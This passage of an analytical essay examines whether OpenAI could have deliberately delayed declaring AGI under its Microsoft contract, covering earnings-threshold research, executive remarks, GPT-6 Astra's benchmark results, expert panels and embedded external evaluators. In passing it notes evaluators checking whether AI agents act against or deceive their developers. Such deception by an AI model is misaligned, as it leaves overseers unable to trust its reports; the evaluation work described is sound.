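Under the 2023 terms, Microsoft's position was more like J&J's, because Microsoft would have lost valuable rights by agreeing that a system passed the $100 billion profit test. If it had refused to agree and OpenAI had sued, OpenAI could have asked for Microsoft's internal forecasts, and a forecast of $150 billion would have been very hard to explain.

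### Looking for delay in large numbers of cases

Accounting researchers have tried to detect this kind of behaviour without access to private communications, by counting how many companies, out of thousands, land just on the convenient side of a threshold. The best-known example, David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev's *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses* (1997), examined the annual profits of US companies from 1976 to 1994.

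Burgstahler and Dichev divided each company's profit by its stock-market value, to compare large companies with small ones, and sorted the results into narrow bands. If nobody is manipulating the figures, the number of companies in each band should be close to the average of the two bands beside it. But fewer companies than expected had small losses, and more than expected had small profits. Burgstahler and Dichev estimated that 30 to 44 percent of the companies heading for a small loss had managed their earnings to report a profit instead.

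Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton (2005) argued that the researchers' own methods could produce this gap. Investors tend to put a lower price on companies that lose money. Suppose one company earns a cent per share and its shares cost $10, while another loses a cent per share and its shares cost $1. Dividing by the share price gives a profit of 0.1 percent and a loss of 1 percent. Both results were one cent from zero, but the loss is now ten times further from zero than the profit, which leaves a gap where small losses should be.

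William Beaver, Maureen McNichols and Karen Nelson (2007) offered another innocent explanation. Profitable companies pay more tax, which pulls their results down towards zero, while companies with losses often have large one-off costs that push their results further below zero. Burgstahler and Elizabeth Chuk (2017) defended the original interpretation. Thomas Gilliam, Frank Heflin and Jeffrey Paterson (2015) found that the gap had disappeared after the United States tightened its accounting laws in 2002. That fits with companies having manipulated their results, though other things changed in those years too.

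Even if Burgstahler and Dichev were right, their method can't identify which companies manipulated their results. Suppose researchers expect 150 companies to report a small profit and find 200. Chance alone would usually move the count by about 12, so an excess of 50 is strong evidence of some other cause. But 150 of the 200 companies did nothing wrong, so the researchers can say only that any given one of the 200 has a one-in-four chance of having adjusted its accounts.

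The method might work for earn-outs because there are many of them. If buyers were delaying milestones, an unusual number of acquired businesses would narrowly miss their targets. For AGI there was only one clause and one declaration to make, so there is no pattern to examine. A good study of earn-outs could at most give an observer a better starting probability than an invented 30 percent, and she would still need the company's own records to go further.

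## What the record from 2023 to 2026 shows

OpenAI has published neither its internal assessments of AGI nor the minutes of any board meeting about declaring it. The public evidence is weaker, consisting of a research paper the company withheld, several years of remarks by executives, and the September 2026 launch of a model that OpenAI's president linked to the arrival of AGI. Executives spoke more boldly after the companies dropped the AGI clause in April 2026, but OpenAI's models also improved a great deal in those months.

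### The paper OpenAI withheld

In 2025, while OpenAI and Microsoft were renegotiating their contract, Wired reported that OpenAI had held back a research paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". The paper divided progress in AI into five levels, whereas the contract distinguished only between AGI and everything before it. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause*, the paper was causing friction with Microsoft over the contract's AGI clause.

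OpenAI had a five-level scale for AI systems by July 2024. The levels were chatbots, systems that can reason, systems that can act for a user, systems that can help to invent things, and systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) compared the scale to the levels used for self-driving cars. The scale did not make clear where AGI belonged. Fortune (2024) raised two possibilities, Level 4, where AI might help to cure cancer, and a sixth level that OpenAI had not described.

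Wired's sources thought the unpublished paper could complicate a declaration of AGI. If, for example, OpenAI had published it, placed its best model on Level 3 and declared AGI six months later, Microsoft's lawyers would have asked why a system two levels from the top of OpenAI's own scale counted as AGI. OpenAI would then have had to argue against its own researchers.

This worry is about losing the freedom to declare AGI, which is nearly the opposite of wanting to delay. A company that wanted to delay would have welcomed a paper that made its models look far from the top. At the time, OpenAI was using a possible declaration as leverage. Windows Central reported that Microsoft could have been stuck in court if it challenged a premature declaration.

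The paper could also have made it harder for OpenAI to delay declaring AGI. If it had described what a Level 5 system does, and a model had later done it, critics could have quoted OpenAI's own words. By keeping the paper private, OpenAI stayed free either to declare AGI or to wait. The paper may also have gone unpublished because it was unfinished.

The paper classified systems but did not report that any had passed a test for AGI. Nothing in the accounts of the paper suggests that OpenAI had a model in 2025 that met the contract's definition, and without such a model OpenAI had no declaration to delay.

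### Executives' statements before and after April 2026

Altman described AGI in several different ways while the clause was in force. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident" it knew how to build AGI. Later that month he was trying to calm rumours on social media that the company had already built it in secret (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). By August he was saying that the term was not useful (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*).

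Windows Central reports that after the October 2025 agreement, Altman suggested on a podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by". In early 2026 he told Forbes, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it." Nadella disagreed, saying he didn't think they were "anywhere close". Altman then said he had meant "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". These quotations come from AivoraAI's *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026*, a second-hand summary, so they deserve less weight than a transcript would.

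Brockman was more careful and still referred to AGI in the future tense. In Big Technology's April 2026 interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said the debate about how far text models could go was over because the technology "is going to go to AGI".

Altman was also using the term AGI in July, three months after the clause ended. He told the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, OpenAI's model at the time, was near the threshold (龙, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*). On another podcast that month he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). The singularity usually means a point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control. It has no agreed test either, and no contract with Microsoft ever depended on it.

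The table sets these remarks, and Brockman's at the September launch, beside what a declaration would have done at the time.

| Date | Speaker and audience | View of AGI | Effect of a declaration at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Altman, to the public | OpenAI knows how to build it | Microsoft loses its rights to the new system; OpenAI risks losing Microsoft's support |
| August 2025 | Altman, to the public | The term is not useful | The same, with the companies bargaining over the clause |
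| Early 2026 | Altman, to a business magazine | Built, or very close | OpenAI can stop paying Microsoft a revenue share once a panel agrees |
| Early 2026 | Nadella, in reply | Nowhere near | Microsoft loses that income |
| April 2026 | Brockman, to a technology journalist | Text models will get there | The same, shortly before the clause ends |
| July 2026 | Altman, on an investors' podcast | Very close | None under the Microsoft contract |
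| September 2026 | Brockman, to reporters at a launch | OpenAI is there | None under the Microsoft contract |

Altman's remarks don't fit well with the idea that OpenAI kept quiet about AGI to protect Microsoft's rights. If it had, its executives should have been cautious before 27 April 2026 and much bolder soon afterwards. But Altman made one of his boldest claims in early 2026, when AGI could still have cost Microsoft billions of dollars. In July, when calling GPT-5.6 AGI would have cost Microsoft nothing under the contract, he said only that it was close.

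The disagreement between Altman and Nadella fits their companies' interests better, since OpenAI would have gained from AGI in early 2026 and Microsoft would have lost. But both may have been sincere, and Altman did back down. A statement by Nadella after April would be more informative, because Microsoft no longer loses anything under the contract by admitting that AGI has arrived. If he still said AGI was far away, his earlier scepticism would look more honest.

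Altman's two positions in January 2025 don't contradict each other, because a company can know how to build something without having built it.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026, 129 days after the companies announced the end of the clause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is designed to use a computer as a person does, by moving between programs, filling in forms and producing finished documents. Brockman ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

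TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman as saying of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) relays a similar quotation from The Washington Post, along with his remark that readers should decide for themselves.

A reporter then asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman did not answer yes or no, but replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached to it and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". This account comes from The New Stack, which Siegler quotes at length in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The Chinese technology site Huxiu describes the same exchange in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026).

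OpenAI made no formal declaration at the launch and had not announced one while the clause was in force. Brockman gave only his own belief, though some headlines turned this into a claim that AGI had arrived. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) compares his claim to dating the start of the smartphone era, which people can do only in retrospect and without any measurement.

By September, declaring AGI would no longer have changed what Microsoft could sell, so the Microsoft contract gave the board no reason to do it. The board could still have decided whether Astra met the Charter's definition, and the nonprofit's supporters might have wanted to know.

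Brockman had been less definite in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said the industry was in "the AGI era now", but that the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment when everyone would agree that AGI had arrived, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". If he meant this, he had an honest reason for never asking the board to name a date.

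Altman's remarks around the launch depended on whom he was talking to. Shortly beforehand, he called AGI an extremely vague term and came close to dismissing it as irrelevant marketing, according to 吴's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026). But at a preview for important customers, he predicted that Astra would invent new things that mattered and called this "a very AGI-like thing" (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). In an interview about the government's safety review of the model, he called it only "a significant step forward" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

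Chief executives often praise a product more warmly to potential buyers than to other audiences, so the difference means little. OpenAI's executives also disagreed with each other about progress towards AGI. Huxiu counted three answers from three of them: before the end of the year, 80 percent of the way there, and Brockman's spiritual concept. If they had secretly agreed that they had AGI and wanted to hide it, they would probably have coordinated their answers better.

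OpenAI executives used the word "spiritual" about AGI both before and after the April change. Altman used it in early 2026 to withdraw a claim that, taken literally, threatened Microsoft's income. Brockman used it in September to explain why his own claim was not formal. Both could therefore say that OpenAI had more or less built AGI without anyone having to act on it.

### Whether Astra met the definition

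Brockman could point to Astra's test results. The model scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests a model in unfamiliar puzzle environments without giving it the rules. The average human tester scored 48 percent, according to TechRepublic.

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the software connecting it to the puzzles. It scored 62.7 percent with the standard software that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, uses for every company's model. It scored 99.9 percent with software that let it keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. 吴 doesn't consider this cheating, since AI systems in ordinary use also have memory and tools, but points out that the lower score is closer to a measure of the model alone.

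Under the 2019 contract, the higher score would arguably have been the relevant one, because the contract's definition referred to "a system", not a bare model. But in August, Nvidia had reported a score of 100 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 puzzles (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). It had added memory and tools to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored roughly 30 percent without them. If a system's nearly perfect score proved it was AGI, Nvidia would have built AGI a month before Astra, using another company's model. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

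A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with decades of proposed tests and concluded that no generally accepted test exists. It also found that neither Brockman nor Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had said that "AGI has arrived", had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

The proposed tests ask for very different things:

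- Alan Turing's imitation game asks whether a machine can hold a conversation like a person's. For this one the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models.
- The coffee test, named after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks whether a machine can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, so it needs a body.
- Nils Nilsson's employment test asks whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid to do.
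- Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would accept success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

Nilsson's test is closest to OpenAI's definition because both are about paid work. A machine that can't make coffee might still outperform people at most economically valuable work, and one that converses perfectly might not be able to hold a job.

Astra did less well on tests that resemble paid work. The AGI Society lists its scores as 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, which covers complex professional tasks, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office procedures. These figures also don't show whether Astra meets the definition, which compares machines with people. A model that completes 41 percent of a set of tasks outperforms people if they would complete 30 percent,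 but not if they would complete 90 percent.

Reliability is a bigger obstacle to calling AI systems "highly autonomous". According to Huxiu, Astra can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 percent. Even 80 percent is low for many jobs. If each task is independent, a worker who succeeds at 80 percent of them completes three in a row only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Huxiu also describes a San Francisco shop that lost $62,000 in four months under an AI manager that fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately.

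TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials did not include GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. The omission was unlikely to be a deliberate attempt to delay declaring AGI, because by September OpenAI had no contractual reason to hide a high score, and a high score would have been the best support for Brockman's claim. A disappointing score is a more plausible reason, though OpenAI may also have considered the test out of date.

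OpenAI's most impressive result that month was a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company published it a few days after launching Astra. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI credited the proof to an internal model more capable than Astra and used Astra to put the proof into a form that a computer could check. This means that OpenAI had a stronger system in its laboratory while reporters were debating whether Astra was AGI.

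On the public evidence, Astra was probably not AGI under the 2019 definition, mainly because nobody had shown that it was better than people at most paid work. Bauschard reached much the same verdict and called it "Proto-AGI". Australian specialists also disputed Brockman's claim, as the headline of Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) indicates. This disagreement doesn't prove that AGI has not arrived, although Huxiu argues that it does because a real AGI would end the argument. A system could do most jobs better than people while experts still argued about what to call it, and the contract never required them to agree.

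### Why the claim came in September

Brockman's answer to the reporter is the best evidence that the clause affected how OpenAI's executives talked about AGI. When the reporter asked about a formal declaration, Brockman brought up the contract. While the clause was in force, a statement by OpenAI's president that the company had AGI could have ended up in court. Microsoft might have treated it as a sign that OpenAI was about to cut it off, and a critic could have quoted it to argue that the board was late in declaring AGI. Lawyers would normally tell executives to avoid such statements, whether or not anyone was delaying a declaration.

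By September the statement carried little contractual risk. Under the original terms, Microsoft would have had no right to a system that the board had declared to be AGI, but now it could sell Astra regardless of what Brockman called it. Franzen reports that OpenAI planned to offer Astra through both Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's cloud.

But the end of the clause doesn't explain why Brockman waited until September. If the contract had been the only thing holding OpenAI's executives back, they could have announced the AGI era in May. Brockman announced it when he had a much better model to show. Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher, said at the briefing that Astra was the company's largest training run and a bigger improvement than its predecessor had been. Huang made his own announcement three days after Brockman. He had a commercial interest too, since Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI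 trains its models, but he had no AGI clause to worry about, so the Microsoft contract can't explain what he said.

Marketing is another obvious explanation. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced new or updated models that week, according to Fried, and "a better model for filling in forms" would not have made many headlines. Siegler thinks AGI had become "a marketing term" and that Brockman was using it as one, and sees no downside for OpenAI in doing so. Marketing explains why an executive would want to make the claim at a launch, but OpenAI also wanted publicity for the models it released before April 2026. The better model and the end of the clause are both plausible reasons why this launch was different.

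OpenAI's planned stock-market listing gave it another reason to impress investors, who might pay more for a company that had reached AGI. It also gave OpenAI a reason to be careful, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements. A formal declaration that later looked false would have been riskier than a personal opinion from an executive who told readers to make up their own minds. The listing may therefore explain Brockman's wording better than it explains his timing.

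The easiest explanation to rule out is that Brockman made his claim to get money from Amazon. Even if AGI was the undisclosed milestone in Amazon's contract, the claim could not have triggered another payment, because Amazon had already paid its full $50 billion by the end of July.

These explanations can be put into rough numbers, all of them invented. Suppose an observer starts with a 30 percent chance that OpenAI had been deliberately delaying a declaration. She thinks a company that had been delaying would make a claim like Brockman's within six months of the clause ending 70 percent of the time. She puts the figure for an honest company at 50 percent, because it would have had a much better model to promote. Her estimate rises only to 37.5 percent:

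(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.21 / 0.56 = 0.375

She then considers Altman's remark in July, three months after the clause ended, that AGI was close but not here. She estimates a 40 percent chance that a chief executive would say this at that point if his company had been hiding AGI, and a 60 percent chance if it had not. Her estimate falls to about 29 percent, slightly below where she started. Someone else could choose different figures, but any that made these public remarks decisive would be hard to justify.

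### The evidence that is missing

Knowing when OpenAI finished training Astra would help establish whether the board could have deliberately delayed declaring AGI. Deliberate delay under the clause requires the board to have had evidence of AGI before 27 April 2026, and Astra can't have provided it if it didn't exist by then. OpenAI sometimes keeps a finished model for months before releasing it. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022 and that OpenAI launched it the following March, after what he called a six-month delay. He also said its importance was obvious to the staff from the first time they talked to it.

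If OpenAI held Astra for six months as well, it had the model by early March, about eight weeks before the clause ended. During those weeks, OpenAI's president would have had access to a model he later linked to the arrival of AGI, while Microsoft's revenue share still depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. If OpenAI finished Astra in June, the launch has almost no bearing on whether anyone delayed a declaration. OpenAI slowed the release in August to do more safety testing, so some time passed between training and launch, but this doesn't establish when training ended. The same question applies to the internal model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

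An investigator would next want every internal report from before 27 April that compared a model with the contract's definition, especially any GDPval results that OpenAI did not publish. Evidence that a model already did most paid work better than people would count seriously against the company, while evidence that the model was unreliable after an hour would support the directors' silence. The investigator would also want to know whether anyone cancelled a test and, if so, what the early results were.

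Connecting those reports to a decision would require the board's minutes. The board announced nothing, which is consistent with three possibilities. The directors may have seen strong evidence, discussed what a declaration would cost, and then put the question off, which would come close to proving deliberate delay. They may have studied the evidence and found it unconvincing. Or the executives may never have raised the subject with them.

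Records about the "Five Levels" paper could show why OpenAI withheld it. An email from a reviewer who found the paper weak would suggest an innocent reason, while one from a lawyer worried about the negotiations would confirm what Wired's sources said. Even the lawyer's email would probably show that OpenAI wanted to keep its right to declare AGI, not that it already had AGI.

The negotiating papers from early 2026 might be the most revealing, because OpenAI had to decide what the clause was worth before giving it up. Suppose OpenAI's remaining payments to Microsoft were worth $20 billion, and its finance department valued the chance to end them by declaring AGI at $1 billion. Ignoring legal costs and the timing of the payments, that would imply the department saw about a one-in-twenty chance that OpenAI could declare AGI and have the expert panel agree. A valuation of $15 billion would imply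 it thought a successful declaration was likely. Such an estimate would have been written for colleagues who were about to rely on it, unlike a remark on a podcast.

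## Giving the decision to people without a stake

An obvious way to prevent deliberate delay is to let somebody without a stake decide. OpenAI tried this twice, first with a nonprofit board on which most directors owned no shares, and then with a panel of outside experts. Google and the London AI lab DeepMind had agreed on their own version before OpenAI existed.

| Design | Who could start the process | Who decided | What they could see | Who appointed them |
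|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, from 2019 | The board | The board | Whatever executives showed them | The board itself |
| Expert panel, October 2025 to April 2026 | Only OpenAI, by declaring AGI | The panel | Undisclosed | Reportedly OpenAI and Microsoft |
| DeepMind's ethics board, from 2014 | Undisclosed | Reportedly the ethics board, at least on how to use AGI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

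### Directors without shares

OpenAI limited how many directors could own shares and barred those who did from votes where they had a conflict of interest, and Microsoft had no vote on the board. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*, Casey added a legal reason for leaving the AGI decision to directors. Corporate law generally requires them to oversee matters that are important enough to the organisation's mission, so a board that never asked its executives about AGI would have been hard to defend.

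These rules deal with directors who would personally lose money. If one director owns $10 million of shares, she can leave the room while the others vote. But if Microsoft might respond to a declaration by cutting back OpenAI's computing power, all the directors share that worry, and excusing everyone who has it would leave nobody to vote. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Altman took no equity in the restructured company. Under a rule based only on shares, he would count as disinterested, even though he runs the business that a dispute with Microsoft would damage.

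The nonprofit also became much richer. Before the restructuring of October 2025, it held about 2 percent of the equity and a right to all profits above the caps, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*. The board's chair, Taylor (2025), announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that its stake after the restructuring was worth about $130 billion. If a dispute with Microsoft had then reduced OpenAI's value by 10 percent, the nonprofit would have lost about $13 billion.

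The nonprofit also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares in the future. OpenAI says the warrant pays out if the share price passes a set level, and the number of shares depends on how far the price is above that level after 15 years. None of this money goes to the directors personally, but a conscientious director could still delay declaring AGI for commercial reasons if she believed that protecting $130 billion for charity mattered more than declaring it on time.

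The restructuring kept the commitment to a majority of independent directors but ended the nonprofit's governance of AGI, according to the comparison in Not For Private Gain's update. In 80,000 Hours' interview *OpenAI*, Tyler Whitmer, a critic of the restructuring, makes the same complaint, since Microsoft could now sell AGI through 2032. The restructuring therefore reduced what the directors' decision controlled, while leaving them about as independent as before.

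### The expert panel of October 2025

Some coverage overstated the power of the panel that had to verify OpenAI's declaration of AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* described the panel's experts as the people who would "make that call". But according to OpenAI's announcement, the panel acts only "once AGI is declared by OpenAI".

The panel could therefore block a premature declaration but could not start an overdue one. If OpenAI declared AGI too early, the experts could refuse to confirm it, and Microsoft would keep collecting its revenue share. If OpenAI had AGI but did not declare it, the experts had nothing to verify, and the contract would not have changed even if they had all privately agreed that OpenAI's latest model was AGI.

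Neither of the companies that negotiated the terms had much reason to ask for protection against a late declaration. Microsoft had an incentive to "add friction" to a declaration, as the news analysis *OpenAI has an AGI problem* puts it, while OpenAI wanted to be able to declare AGI quickly. OpenAI was in a poor position to refuse what Microsoft wanted, because it stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not complete its restructuring by the end of the year.

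The panel might still have reduced delay a little by making an honest declaration cheaper. In the earlier example, ending Microsoft's rights is worth $20 billion to OpenAI, a dispute costs $15 billion, and OpenAI has an even chance of winning. Its expected gain of $10 billion is less than the cost of the dispute, so it waits. Suppose both companies trust the panel enough to accept its ruling without going to court, which cuts the cost of the dispute to $5 billion. With the same chance of winning, OpenAI expects to come out $5 billion ahead, so it declares AGI. This works only if the panel is quick and both companies respect it. If the companies spend a year arguing over who should sit on the panel, it makes a declaration more expensive.

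The announcement also tied different rights to different events:

- Microsoft's revenue share and its rights to research IP depended on verification, though the research rights also had a final date.
- Its exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through Azure, lasted "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", with no mention of the panel.
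- A limit on the computing power Microsoft could use to build its own AGI from OpenAI's technology applied until OpenAI declared AGI.

If OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had rejected the declaration, Microsoft would apparently have been freed from the computing limit and kept its revenue share. That gave Microsoft a reason to welcome a declaration, though probably a small one, because the limit was already far above the size of the systems used to train leading models.

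Research IP also included models that OpenAI built only for internal use, so Microsoft had rights to technology that almost nobody else outside OpenAI could examine. Microsoft may have been the outsider best placed to notice an undeclared AGI, but it would have lost those rights and its revenue share if a panel had confirmed that AGI had been reached.

### What the companies disclosed about the panel

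*Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft did not disclose who would serve on the panel or how they would choose its members. The Decoder says the companies would appoint the experts themselves and gave no criteria. The announcement also set no deadline for the panel's decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* concluded that the companies with the most at stake were still "the ones making the call".

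That goes a bit far, since a company can appoint an expert without controlling the verdict. In commercial arbitration, each side often picks one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. But small procedural details could have decided the outcome. If each company had picked half the panel and the panel had tied, the declaration would presumably have gone unverified and Microsoft would have kept its rights.

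Finding experts without a stake would also have been difficult. Many people who understand the most advanced models have worked for OpenAI or a competitor, and may own shares in these companies. A retired professor with no investments would be easier to defend as neutral, but might need months to learn how to test the system properly.

The panel was part of the contract for only six months. Neither company publicly named a member, and they may never have appointed anyone, since there was no declaration to verify.

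### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to 1843 Magazine's *DeepMind and Google*. Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, had spent much of the previous year negotiating the terms. He wanted Google's money and computing power without giving up control, which is roughly what OpenAI later wanted from Microsoft. Unlike Microsoft, however, Google bought the whole company.

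9to5Google, citing the magazine's article, reports that the two sides signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the purchase. The agreement was meant to stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's technology on its own. An ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". The magazine's source is an unnamed person familiar with the deal.

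If this wording is accurate, the agreement gave the ethics board control as soon as AGI was created, whether or not anyone announced it. Google would then have gained no rights by staying silent. In practice, somebody would still have had to notice that the system was AGI and tell the board, and Google could have kept using the system in its products until then.

The agreement could also have encouraged DeepMind to declare AGI too early. Futurism took the safeguards to mean that AGI might stay with Hassabis and his team instead of becoming another Google product. If members of that team sat on the ethics board, they would have gained control of DeepMind's most valuable system by deciding that it was AGI.

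Nobody outside the two companies could check how the board worked. The public learned of the board only through a leak to The Information. Three years after the purchase, DeepMind was still refusing to say who sat on the board, what they discussed or whether they had officially met, according to a Guardian article reproduced by the Oxford Martin School. DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021 and merged DeepMind with its Google Brain laboratory in 2023. It is not publicly known whether the agreement survived.

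Even a well-written agreement would have been hard to enforce. Google owned DeepMind, so if it had ignored the ethics board, DeepMind's managers would have had to sue their own employer. OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft was easier to enforce because Microsoft did not own OpenAI, and either company could sue the other.

### Looking inside the laboratory

To detect an overdue declaration, outsiders would need the power to open a review without the company's permission, examine its unreleased models and publish their findings. The evaluators who began working inside AI companies in 2026 have some of these powers. They assess safety and do not rule on commercial milestones, but their agreements with the companies are good evidence of what companies can tolerate.

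Companies can clearly give outsiders access to unreleased models. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment period ended on 16 March, six weeks before OpenAI and Microsoft announced the end of the AGI clause, so METR was examining OpenAI's best models while Microsoft's revenue share still depended on AGI. METR was looking for signs that AI agents might act against their developers, and nobody had asked it whether a model met the contract's definition of AGI.

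Evaluators also need to see models early. Outside testers used to get only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses risks that arise earlier in development. Testing this late also misses delays in declaring AGI. An evaluator who finds in September that a model meets the definition of AGI can't tell whether it already did in March without the saved versions from training and the dates of the company's own tests.

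Anthropic went further in October 2026, giving six METR employees equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that they can publish their conclusions without a veto from the company, though Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

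### A threshold that a company may have crossed

METR has already come close to finding that a company was late to recognise a milestone. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the risk that AI will greatly accelerate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

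METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public August report, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". It was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under 2 and said a factor above 2 seemed plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

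The difference between Anthropic's private and public assessments looks more like honest doubt about a borderline result, reported with too much confidence, than deliberate delay. A figure of 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below 2, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, and it gave METR the private report voluntarily. Although far from proof, a difference like this is one of the strongest kinds of evidence of deliberate delay, and outsiders would not have found this one without access.

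The public can't check METR's reasoning very well. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had warned in September against relying on evaluators' opaque judgment, partly because the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. The same concern applies to deciding whether a system is AGI, since there is no settled test for that either.

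Redaction might be less of an obstacle in a contract dispute, because the companies' lawyers could read the full report in confidence, as lawyers often do with trade secrets in court. The public would still have to trust the result without seeing the full report.

### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a sensible standard that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they assess nor depend on it. METR partly meets this standard, because it is funded by donations but depends on AI companies for access and free use of their models. An evaluator can't evaluate anything without access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

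Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for accountants.

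Friendship has not kept METR from criticising Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the small sample and the wording of a staff survey. METR's November findings were also unflattering. But Gyges is right that METR's access is revocable, and this would matter more if METR's verdict could cost a company billions of dollars.

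A ban on owning shares can also miss other kinds of stake. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, is one of the four evaluators OpenAI announced in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to be agreeable, even if it owns no shares today.

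### OpenAI's narrower agreements

In September 2026 Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November, give them less. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by a team of six from Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers. The team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

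Deliberate delay would be hard to prove without internal messages. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the judge learned from managers' emails and texts why they had acted as they did. An evaluator who saw only models and test results could establish that a system met the definition of AGI, but would struggle to show that the directors knew this and waited for commercial reasons.

Apollo's publishing terms are better. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

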